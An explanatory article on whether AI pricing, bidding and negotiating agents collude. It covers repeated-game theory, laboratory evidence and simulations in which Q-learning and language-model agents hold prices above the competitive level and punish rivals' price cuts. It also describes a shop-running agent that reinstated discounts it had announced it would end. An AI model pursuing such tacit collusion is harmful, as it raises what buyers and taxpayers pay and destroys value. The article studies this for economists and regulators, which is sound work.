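# Collusion and cooperation among AI agents that price, bid and negotiate for firms

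## What are pricing, bidding and negotiating agents, and what counts as collusion?

A pricing agent is a computer program that decides what a firm charges, without a person approving each price. Bidding agents do the same for offers in auctions, and negotiating agents bargain over the terms of individual deals. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing software for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. Firms now leave more of the decision to software, and often their rivals do too. When several sellers in a market use software to set prices, what a buyer pays depends on how the programs respond to one another. Economists and regulators worry that the programs may settle on high prices that no person agreed to.

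In the spring of 2025, for example, Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop, a fridge of snacks in its San Francisco office, for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The instructions, which Anthropic published in *Project Vend*, said that the model owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, chat with customers and change the prices at the checkout.

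The agent priced badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the staff switched to newer models and made the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting prices. Prices went up and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

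Models have improved since. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the benchmark in September 2026, with an average final bank balance of about $15,500. None of this is evidence about collusion, because the office shop had no rival.

Larger firms have begun to use similar tools. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI for pricing, along with Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace and the largest in China. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports Delta's announcement that generative AI determines a portion of its domestic fares. Both papers mention these cases only briefly, so it is unclear how much of the final price the model decides and how much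 a person or an older program does. Anthropic has also published a blueprint, *Building Commerce Agents with Claude*, meant to get a firm's commerce agent running within days, though this is only indirect evidence of what shops use.

### Two kinds of agent

Researchers have mostly studied two sorts of program. The older sort learns by trial and error. It starts with no knowledge of the market, tries different prices and gradually favours the more profitable ones. The usual example is Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation.

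It is unclear how many firms set prices with Q-learning or anything like it. In 2015 more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing, according to research that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) cite in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, but automated pricing includes fixed rules such as "match the cheapest rival". Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread. Researchers study it more because it is simple than because firms use it. A few parameters describe it completely, and each has an economic meaning.

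The newer sort is a language-model agent. A large language model takes text in and gives text out. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, and then to give answers that people rate highly. To turn one into a pricing agent, a programmer has to build a loop around it. In the version that Fish and colleagues built, the model receives a fresh text in every period, which contains

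- the goal, in everyday words: the top priority is to maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the cost of one unit, and a remark meant to discourage absurdly high prices;
- the last 100 periods of history, with every firm's prices but only its own sales and profit;
- the plans and insights that the model wrote down the period before.

The model then explains its reasoning, writes new plans and sets a price. Each call to the model is a separate computation with no memory of the last one, so without its notes the agent would have the figures but none of its earlier reasoning. The instructions, memory, visible history, and the frequency and format of the model's answers make up the deployment, and two deployments of the same model can price quite differently.

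A Q-learning program learns only from experience in its own market, which took hundreds of thousands of periods in simulations by Calvano and colleagues. A language model can set a sensible price after a handful of periods. It may also draw on material about competition in its training text, including, as Keppo and colleagues point out, textbook chapters on markets with few sellers.

Economic theory normally assumes that a firm pursues profit. That assumption fits a program whose only signal is profit, but it is less obviously true of a model that people have trained to be agreeable and then told to make money. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that we cannot be sure what AI agents are optimising. Anthropic suspected that the model's training to be helpful caused many of the bad deals in its own shop.

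### The standard test market

Most of the experiments use one artificial market or a close variant of it. Calvano and colleagues used it to study Q-learning, and Fish and colleagues reused it with language models so that the results could be compared. Two firms sell similar but not identical products and set prices repeatedly. In each period, they choose their prices simultaneously, buyers respond, and each firm collects its profit and sees the other's price.

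Each buyer takes one unit from firm 1, one unit from firm 2, or nothing. The share that goes to firm 1 follows a formula that economists call logit demand:

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of both products, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. As it approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes, and the slightest price difference sends every buyer to the cheaper one. A product's share is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all the options, and attractiveness falls as the price rises. The standard values are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, and a unit costs 1 to make. A firm's profit is its price minus 1, times the units it sells.

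Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is about 1.47 here. At that price, neither firm would gain by changing its own price if they competed only once. It is above the cost of 1 because the products differ, so a firm keeps some customers even when its rival charges slightly less. With identical products and equal costs, competition would push the price down to cost. The monopoly price, about 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximize their joint profit.

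How far a pair of agents has moved from the first benchmark towards the second is the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit measure is 0 when the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would. The table gives a worked example with 100 potential buyers and both firms charging the same price. Buyers' surplus is the standard measure, in money, of what buyers gain from the market after subtracting what they pay.

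| Price at both firms | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers who buy nothing | Buyers' surplus | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 6 | 71.5 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 13 | 50.8 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.7 | 27 | 32.7 | 1 |

For the middle row, Δ = (30.4 − 22.3) ÷ (33.7 − 22.3) = 0.71. The price of 1.70 is halfway between the benchmarks but brings in 71% of the extra profit, because the profit curve flattens near the top. So a Δ of 0.7 or 0.8 does not mean that prices are 70 or 80% of the way to the monopoly level.

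In the middle row, if one firm cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.70, its profit rises from 30.4 to 32.0 and the other's falls to about 25. A price of 1.70 therefore would not last if the firms competed only once. If they compete repeatedly, whether it lasts depends on how each firm expects the other to respond to a cut.

Fish and colleagues changed two details for their language models, neither of which affects the economics. They scaled sales up to a market of 100, since "80.4 units sold" seemed more natural for a model to read than "0.804 units". They also ran the market in three different currency scales, because a language model, unlike a table of numbers, might behave differently depending on whether a price is 1.50 or 15.

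### Cooperation, and at whose expense

Game theorists say that two sellers "cooperate" when both keep their prices up. Buyers are not part of this cooperation. Between the first and last rows of the table, the two firms together gain about 23 and the buyers lose about 39. The difference of 16 is lost to everyone, because some purchases no longer happen even though the product is worth more to the buyer than it costs to make. At the monopoly price, 27 buyers in 100 go without, compared with 6 under competition. This is why competition authorities treat high prices among rivals as a loss to the economy and not merely as a transfer from buyers to sellers.

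Bidders who collude to keep their bids low in an auction pay less for the goods, and the seller receives less. When firms bid for public contracts, the taxpayer is the buyer and pays more for the work if the bids are rigged.

Cooperation between a buyer and a seller is different from collusion. Suppose a snowboard is worth $40 to its owner and $90 to a colleague. Any price in between leaves both better off, and if they fail to agree, they lose the $50 of value that the trade would have created. Anthropic set up such a market in its San Francisco office in December 2025. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and each employee's agent received $100. The agents negotiated 186 deals with each other, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel with books, found that the agents traded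 well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they were trading for.

Even here, the buyer and seller have conflicting interests over where the price falls between 40 and 90. An owner does better with a patient agent, but Hadfield and Koh warn that if everybody picks one, deals that would have helped both sides may fall through. Still, outsiders usually have no reason to want a buyer and a seller to cooperate less, whereas they do have a reason to want less cooperation between two rival sellers.

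### When is a high price collusion?

Suppose both firms in the test market charge 1.70 month after month. That price is supracompetitive, meaning above the competitive price, but an observer can't tell from the price alone what caused it.

Explicit collusion occurs when rivals communicate and agree to raise prices, share out customers or rig bids. They can use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to keep to the agreement. This was an ordinary cartel, and plainly illegal. The CMA warns that firms can also break the law by passing confidential information to each other through a shared software supplier, even if they never speak to each other.

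Firms may also collude tacitly, with each holding its price because it expects a cut to provoke one in return. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes such firms as coordinating simply by watching and matching each other's behaviour, without making an agreement or sending messages. As of 2019, most countries did not treat this as illegal (World Economic Forum, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*). The reasoning was that people rarely manage it without talking, and that a court would struggle to tell it from innocent pricing. Sethi argues that this reasoning does not carry over to algorithms, and that existing antitrust law can be applied to them.

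The agents may instead be bad at their job. Neither may have tried 1.60 often enough to learn that it would be more profitable. Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 that Q-learning programs restricted output and so raised prices, which they called collusion. But some of their programs had no memory of past moves and took no account of future profits. These programs could not punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, yet they restricted output even more than the others. Calvano and colleagues therefore doubt that this was collusion at all. For them, as for many economists, collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes the high price worth keeping. They add that the distinction matters in practice, because a firm would soon drop a program that overprices by mistake but might keep one that overprices because doing so is profitable.

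Other economists define collusion by its result. In a 2024 definition that Fish and colleagues adopt, Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn call it algorithmic collusion whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes "without human design to produce those outcomes". They kept the definition broad because they thought it was too early for a precise one. Keppo and colleagues defend a similar approach by arguing that high prices harm buyers however the algorithms arrive at them. In their experiments, they look for prices that are both stable and above the competitive level.

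Some researchers find the word "collusion" misleading when applied so widely, since it suggests a conspiracy to most readers. *Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of Q-learning, concludes that the algorithm often fails to meet the conditions for autonomous collusion that would be a cartel risk in practice. It can learn collusive strategies, but only over timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. Economists have also tended to assume that a supracompetitive price requires either threats or a seller who fails to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, questions this assumption. If it is wrong, a market can have high prices, competent sellers and no punishment scheme, and neither "collusion" nor "mistake" would describe that market well.

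The narrower usage seems more useful for judging theory, because the theory of repeated games is mainly about why a firm would refrain from cutting its price. Under it, "supracompetitive" describes the price itself, and calling that price the result of "tacit collusion" requires further evidence about how the agents react to a price cut. Researchers can get that evidence in a simulation by forcing one agent to lower its price once and watching what its rival does next, but they can seldom do this in a real market.

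## What does the theory of repeated games predict?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, and each can respond to what the others did before. Whether a price cut pays depends on how much the firm gains now, how much it loses later if its rival responds with its own cut, and how much it cares about later profit.

### When a price cut does not pay

Suppose both firms in the test market charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and follow the same rule: keep charging 1.92 as long as both have always done so, and otherwise charge the competitive price of 1.47 for ever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. With 100 buyers, three profit figures matter:

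- C = 33.75 per period, while both firms hold the monopoly price;
- D = 41.17 in the single period in which one firm cuts to 1.66, its most profitable reply to a rival at 1.92;
- N = 22.29 per period, once both charge the competitive price.

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Profit two periods ahead gets the weight δ², and so on. A firm that never cuts its price therefore expects C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A firm that cuts now gets D once and N in every later period, which adds up to D + δN/(1 − δ). Holding the price is at least as good if

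C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the critical discount factor:

δ ≥ δ* = (D − C) ÷ (D − N) = 7.42 ÷ 18.88 = 0.39

The comparison is the same in every period, so a firm that has no reason to cut its price today has none tomorrow either. The threat is also credible, because once both firms charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its own price. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better at any point by switching to another strategy, even after someone has broken the rule.

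A threshold of 0.39 is very low. A firm that changes prices weekly and discounts the future only because of a 5% annual interest rate has a δ of about 0.999. δ can also represent the probability that the market continues for another period, and a market with a δ of 0.39 would last 1.6 periods on average.

Lower targets need even less patience. Keppo and colleagues prove this for a similar market with a simpler demand formula, and it holds in the test market too:

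| Price both firms try to hold | Profit per firm | Most profitable cut | Profit in the period of the cut | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 1.53 | 27.8 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 30.4 | 1.57 | 32.1 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 1.61 | 36.4 | 0.26 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 1.66 | 41.2 | 0.39 |

Two firms with a δ of 0.2 could not sustain a price of 1.80, but they could sustain 1.70, which brings in most of the extra profit. The highest price that firms can sustain falls as they become less patient, so firms with a δ below δ* may still be able to collude at a lower price.

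The punishment also doesn't have to last forever. In the test market, one period at the competitive price, followed by a return to 1.92, deters a price cut if δ is at least 0.65. Two periods of punishment deter it if δ is at least 0.45. The Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to do something similar, punishing for a limited time and then gradually returning to high prices. Another well-known rule, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

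### What can last, and what will happen

The folk theorem generalises the calculation. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives a version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff.

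The theorem allows many outcomes. Most experiments on the test market set δ at 0.95, and at that level the firms can sustain prices such as 1.92, 1.70 or 1.50. They can also stay at the competitive price of 1.47, because charging it forever is an equilibrium however patient the firms are. The theorem identifies outcomes that can last but doesn't determine which of them will occur. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". Economists have often dealt with it by assuming that firms settle on an equilibrium that is best for them, but this ignores the difficulty of reaching it.

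If both firms in the test market charge 1.47 and one of them alone raises its price to 1.92, its profit falls by nearly half, from 22.3 to 11.8, while its rival's rises to 36.8. The rival would earn only 33.7 by following, so it has a short-run reason to wait. If the rival does follow after one period, the leader recovers its whole loss in the next period and gains in every period after that. But the leader can't know in advance whether the rival will follow.

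The grim-trigger threshold takes no account of this risk, because it assumes that each firm is sure of the other's strategy. The risk is easier to measure if the firms can choose only between 1.92 and 1.47. The table shows the profit of the firm in the row:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by charging the low price whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. In experiments, charging the high price corresponds to "cooperating" and charging the low price to "defecting". A cut to 1.47 earns a firm less than the best cut, to 1.66, so δ* is only 0.21 here.

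Now suppose that a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to play grim trigger or to charge 1.47 for ever. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives the patience a player then needs before it is worth starting with cooperation. If L is the profit of a firm left alone at the high price, the threshold is

(D − C + N − L) ÷ (D − L) = 13.5 ÷ 25.0 = 0.54.

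Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" above this level. The general formula allows any belief about the rival, not just even odds. If talking to the rival raised the firm's confidence that the rival will cooperate from 50% to 90%, the threshold would drop to 0.27, which is one reason to expect more collusion when firms can communicate.

At the usual δ of 0.95, collusion is worth trying in the two-price game if a firm believes there is only a 5% chance that its rival is playing grim trigger. The standard experiment is therefore very favourable to collusion, even after allowing for the risk of going first. But when firms can choose from a full range of prices, they also have to settle on the same high price without discussing it.

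### What makes collusion harder

With more firms, each firm gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, while a firm that cuts its price can take customers from all the others. The table shows the same calculation for the test market with up to five firms.

| Firms | Competitive price | Monopoly price | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 |
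| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 |

The monopoly price rises with the number of firms because each extra firm adds a product that some buyers prefer. Both benchmarks change, so researchers who add firms to an experiment need to recalculate them.

Firms may also differ in patience. Keppo and colleagues show that a price lasts only if every firm's δ is above the threshold for that price, so the least patient firm limits how high the price can be. If one firm has a δ of 0.95 and the other 0.2, they can sustain a price of 1.70 but not 1.80, because 0.2 is below the threshold for 1.80.

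Firms also have to notice a price cut before they can punish it. In 1964 the economist George Stigler described firms that post prices but give secret discounts, so that a rival sees only its own sales. A bad month may then mean that someone has cheated or that demand was weak. If the firms ignore bad months, cheating goes unpunished, but if they react, they will sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated. In a 1984 model of this problem by Edward Green and Robert Porter, a low market price sets off a price war. The firms know that weak demand probably caused the low price, but without occasional price wars they would have no reason not to cheat. A price war in such a market therefore doesn't prove that collusion has failed.

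Keppo and colleagues use a simpler version without false alarms. A firm's rival detects a price cut with probability ρ, and the threshold becomes

δ* = (D − C) ÷ [D − C + ρ(C − N)].

In the test market this gives 0.39 if the rival notices every price cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. A firm's restraint depends on its rival's information rather than its own, so if only one firm can see prices, that firm has more reason to cheat.

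A known last period makes collusion even harder to sustain. If both firms know that period 100 is the last, no punishment can follow a price cut in that period, so both will cut. Their behaviour in period 100 therefore does not depend on what happens in period 99, and they have no reason to hold back in period 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, and if both firms follow it, they compete throughout. Experimenters who want to avoid this end the game at random, with the same chance of continuing after every period.

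Negotiating agents may also meet a different partner each time, and a cheated partner may never get the chance to retaliate. Cooperation is still possible in principle if strangers punish the cheat. In a small group, every agent can stop cooperating after meeting a single cheat, so that cheating spreads and eventually reaches the agent that started it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) emphasises that how much cooperation is possible depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other and which rewards and punishments they can use.

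### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, pairs played a game that ended after a random number of rounds, then started a new game with someone else. By their seventh game, 14% of participants opened with cooperation where δ was too low to sustain it. Where δ was high enough, 49% did, so meeting the condition makes cooperation more likely but is far from enough to ensure it.

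The second threshold, which allows for doubt about the other player, explains people's behavior better than the first. Where cooperation was risk dominant, 56% of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh game and 63% in the first round of the fifteenth. Where cooperation was sustainable but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as if they were meeting only once. Many people defected even above the second threshold, and cooperation became common only where trying it carried little risk.

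Experience changed behaviour a lot. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. People were also 12 points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had started by cooperating. In their earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience with games where theory rules it out.

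Three very simple strategies, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, together accounted for a majority of the strategies people used in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which researchers had estimated them. Participants did punish defection, as the theory requires. They were more forgiving when they could see the other player's choices only with errors, often waiting for two or three bad signals before reacting.

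Laboratory evidence is mixed on how much hidden actions reduce cooperation. In one experiment with 16 people, cooperation was 68% when players learned afterwards which bad results were accidents, and 21% when they did not. In a later, larger experiment, each player received a private signal that was wrong one time in ten, and 61% still opened with cooperation, compared with 65% when they could see everything. Hiding prices may therefore reduce collusion less than expected if the signals are fairly accurate.

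Whether players knew when the game would end had a clearer effect. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found more cooperation in games with a random end than in games with a known last round. Many people cooperate early in games of known length but hardly any do at the end, so they do not reason all the way back from the last round. When partners changed anonymously after every round, cooperation in groups of 6 and 14 fell to roughly the level seen when players meet only once. It stayed higher in groups of 4, especially if players could see what each person had done.

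In all these experiments a participant who defects may be making a mistake or may simply distrust the other person. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the distrust. Their participants played a computer program, knew that it followed grim trigger, and saw its next move before choosing their own. Cooperation paid 75 points, defecting against a cooperating program paid 120, and mutual defection paid 30. The threshold is (120 − 75) ÷ (120 − 30) = 0.5. The right policy was therefore to cooperate in every round when the chance of continuing was above one half, and to defect in every round when it was below. (The researchers chose grim trigger partly because tit-for-tat punishes less: with these payoffs it would have raised the threshold to 0.75, according to the 2021 version of the paper.)

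In two groups of students and one of online workers, only 1–3% of participants followed that policy throughout. Participants did cooperate more when the game was more likely to continue. Among the first group of students, cooperation in the first round rose from 10% at a δ of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7, a much steeper rise than in games between people. But at 0.4, where defecting earns more points, more than half cooperated. Between 40% and 54% of each group cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which could only lose them points, because the program never cooperated again after a defection. Many also switched from cooperation to defection partway through a game, apparently trying to guess the final round, although the chance of ending was the same in every round.

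Distrust thus only partly explains why people depart from the theory, since they also make plain errors when they have nobody to distrust. The steeper response to δ suggests that distrust is still an important reason. Consistent with this, *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) found that the theoretical threshold predicted people's choices better when they faced a profit-maximising algorithm. For judging AI agents, the evidence from people supports the direction of the theory's effects much more than its exact cut-off points.

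### Predictions to test on AI agents

1. **Patience.** Agents that care more about future profit sustain higher prices. Agents that care only about the current period charge the competitive price.
2. **Punishment.** If an experimenter forces one agent to cut its price, its rival responds with a lower price, for long enough to make the cut unprofitable.
3. **Number of firms.** With more firms, collusion needs more patience, so the profit gain Δ should fall, measured against the benchmarks for that number of firms.
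4. **Unequal patience.** A patient agent paired with an impatient one gets no further than the impatient one's δ allows.
5. **Hidden prices.** Prices fall when agents cannot see each other's prices. If they see only their own fluctuating sales, price wars break out now and then although nobody has cheated.
6. **A known end.** Agents that know the last period cut their prices in it. If they reason backwards, they cut earlier, possibly from the start.
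7. **Changing partners.** Cooperation is weaker among strangers, and recovers if agents can see how a new partner treated others.
8. **The risk of going first.** A heavier loss from cooperating alone makes cooperation rarer, even though it leaves δ* unchanged. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) found that algorithms cooperate less than people do when cooperation is very risky.
9. **Messages.** Agents that can talk to each other collude at lower levels of patience, because each is surer of what the other will do.
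10. **Different outcomes from the same set-up.** Many equilibria exist, so identical agents in identical markets may settle at different prices, depending on their early moves.
11. **Units and fixed sums.** δ* is a ratio of differences between profits. Multiplying every profit by ten, or subtracting the same fixed cost from each, leaves it unchanged and should not affect behaviour. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data such changes made no significant difference to people, but they would matter to an agent that treats losses differently from gains.

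## Do algorithms that learn by trial and error end up colluding?

A Q-learning program has no built-in knowledge of repeated games, so if two such programs keep prices high and punish price cuts, they must have learned to do so from experience.

### How the program learns

The program's table has a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each period, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

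new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets.

Suppose both firms charged 1.70 last period, and one program now tries 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.70. As in the earlier example, the cut earns it 32.0. Say that its old entry for this move was 600 and that the best entry in the new state is 590. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry is

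0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32.0 + 0.95 × 590) = 510 + 88.9 = 598.9.

Holding 1.70 for ever is worth 30.4 ÷ 0.05 = 608. The rival's reaction to a cut affects the calculation only through the value of the next state. If the rival usually answers with a cut of its own, that state is worth only 590, and repeated updates move the entry for 1.60 towards 32.0 + 0.95 × 590 = 592.5. That is below 608, so the program keeps its price up. If the rival ignored cuts, the next state would be worth at least 608, the entry would rise to 609.6 or more, and the program would learn to undercut. The table can therefore reflect a threat of punishment even though the program has no explicit representation of one.

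The program must also try prices that look unprofitable, or it would never find out if it was wrong about them. The usual method is to pick a random price with probability ε, which shrinks over time, and otherwise to pick the price with the highest entry.

Under mild conditions, a single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy. This is not guaranteed when two programs learn at the same time, because each changes the other's environment. Researchers therefore have to run simulations to see what the programs learn.

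### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning programs in the standard test market, with a δ of 0.95 and prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. They tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how fast exploration fades, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods in a row.

The average profit gain Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 in all the combinations, and 0.85 in the one the researchers examined most closely. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Although the programs were identical, they settled on one common, constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices or moved in short cycles. Such variation is expected in a game with many equilibria.

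The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had settled at 1.78, the other program responded with a price of about 1.54 in the next period, whether the cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. A cut from 1.78 reduced the cheating program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and across all sessions the punishment made cheating unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Pairs that punished more harshly also tended to earn more.

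None of the programs learned grim trigger. A program that explores will eventually cut its price by accident, and under grim trigger a single cut would end the high prices for good. The programs that did well had learned to restart cooperation after a cut.

The researchers also changed the market in several ways:

| Simulation | Δ |
|---|---|
| Two firms, δ = 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Two firms, δ = 0.35 | 0.16 |
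| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Unit costs of 1 and 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Patience generally raises the programs' profit gain, as theory predicts, but like people in the laboratory, they need much more of it than the grim-trigger threshold requires. At a δ of 0.35, two firms could sustain a price of 1.80, which would give a Δ of about 0.9. The programs reached only 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding, because the competitive price was not on their list of prices. As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

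More firms also lowered Δ, again as predicted. This is partly because the table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, so the programs learn less from the same amount of exploration. With more exploration, Δ for three firms rose to about 0.75. The threshold doesn't explain the drop, because even with four firms a δ of 0.95 is far above the 0.56 needed to sustain the monopoly price.

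The weakest point of the experiment is how long the programs took to settle, which averaged 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the parameter range. If they changed prices every 15 minutes, that would be 24 years. Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But a program trained with one partner is of limited use with another. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Δ then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level.

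### Firms that move in turn

Two firms seldom change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had the programs take turns setting prices instead, so each price lasts for two periods. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, and all buyers choose the cheaper firm. Each program's only input is its rival's current price, which keeps the table much smaller than in the other experiment.

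When the programs had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a collusive equilibrium in which they kept to a fixed price and punished any cuts. As the list of prices grew longer, they more often fell into a cycle, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting resumed. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, and it resembles the price patterns in many petrol markets.

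In Klein's market, prices may cycle even when firms compete, so the usual competitive benchmark of price equal to cost would have been too low. Klein instead used the average profit in the most competitive cycle, and the programs' profits still exceeded it. But their cycles were generally not equilibria, since at least one program could have earned more by pricing differently. Trial-and-error learning can thus raise prices without producing the stable mutual deterrence that the theory describes.

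### High prices without punishment

Several economists suspect that many of the high prices in simulations come from poor learning. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated programs that buy, store and resell energy, and suggested that the apparent collusion may come from imperfect exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found large profit margins even among programs that had no memory of past prices or cared only about the current period. As with Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless programs, the threat of retaliation could not have kept their prices high.

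Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out one way this can happen, which they call spontaneous coupling. An example is the two-price game from the last section, played by two programs that have no memory and count only current profit. Each has just two entries, one for the price 1.92 and one for 1.47.

1. Both charge 1.92 and earn 33.7, so the high-price entry is near 33.7.
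2. One program tries 1.47 at random and earns 36.8. After a few such trials, its low-price entry is the higher one and it switches.
3. The other program now earns only 11.8 at the high price. Its high-price entry soon drops below its low-price entry, so it switches too.
4. Both earn 22.3, and their low-price entries sink towards that figure. They rarely try the high price now, so their high-price entries hardly change and still mostly reflect the time when both charged 1.92.
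5. The low-price entries fall below the high-price entries, and both programs return to 1.92 at about the same time.

The programs cooperate most of the time, although the low price always earns more, whatever the rival charges. Each program mistakenly compares the profit when both charge the low price with the profit when both charge the high price. They make this error at the same time because they learn from the same sequence of prices. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), which summarises the proof, the result holds at moderate rates of exploration.

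The cycle depends on stale entries. If a program updates both entries equally fast, for example by working out what the other price would have earned, it learns to charge the low price. But it then needs to know something about demand, which an ordinary Q-learning program does not.

*Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), a reply by the researchers who ran the founding experiment, accepts that spurious collusion exists and traces much of it to how the programs explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had set every entry far too high at the start and left out random exploration. A program set up this way tries each price, earns less than the entry predicted, lowers the entry and moves on to another price. It stops exploring once the entries match what it has been earning. It may then never retry a low price that did badly only because the rival was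 also trying low prices.

Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration in a market for identical products, with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Without memory, the programs that explored at random nearly always ended at about 1.07, the lowest price on the list above cost. Those that started with inflated entries settled much higher. The same difference appeared when the programs had a memory but δ was close to zero. When programs that explored at random had both a memory and a high δ, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

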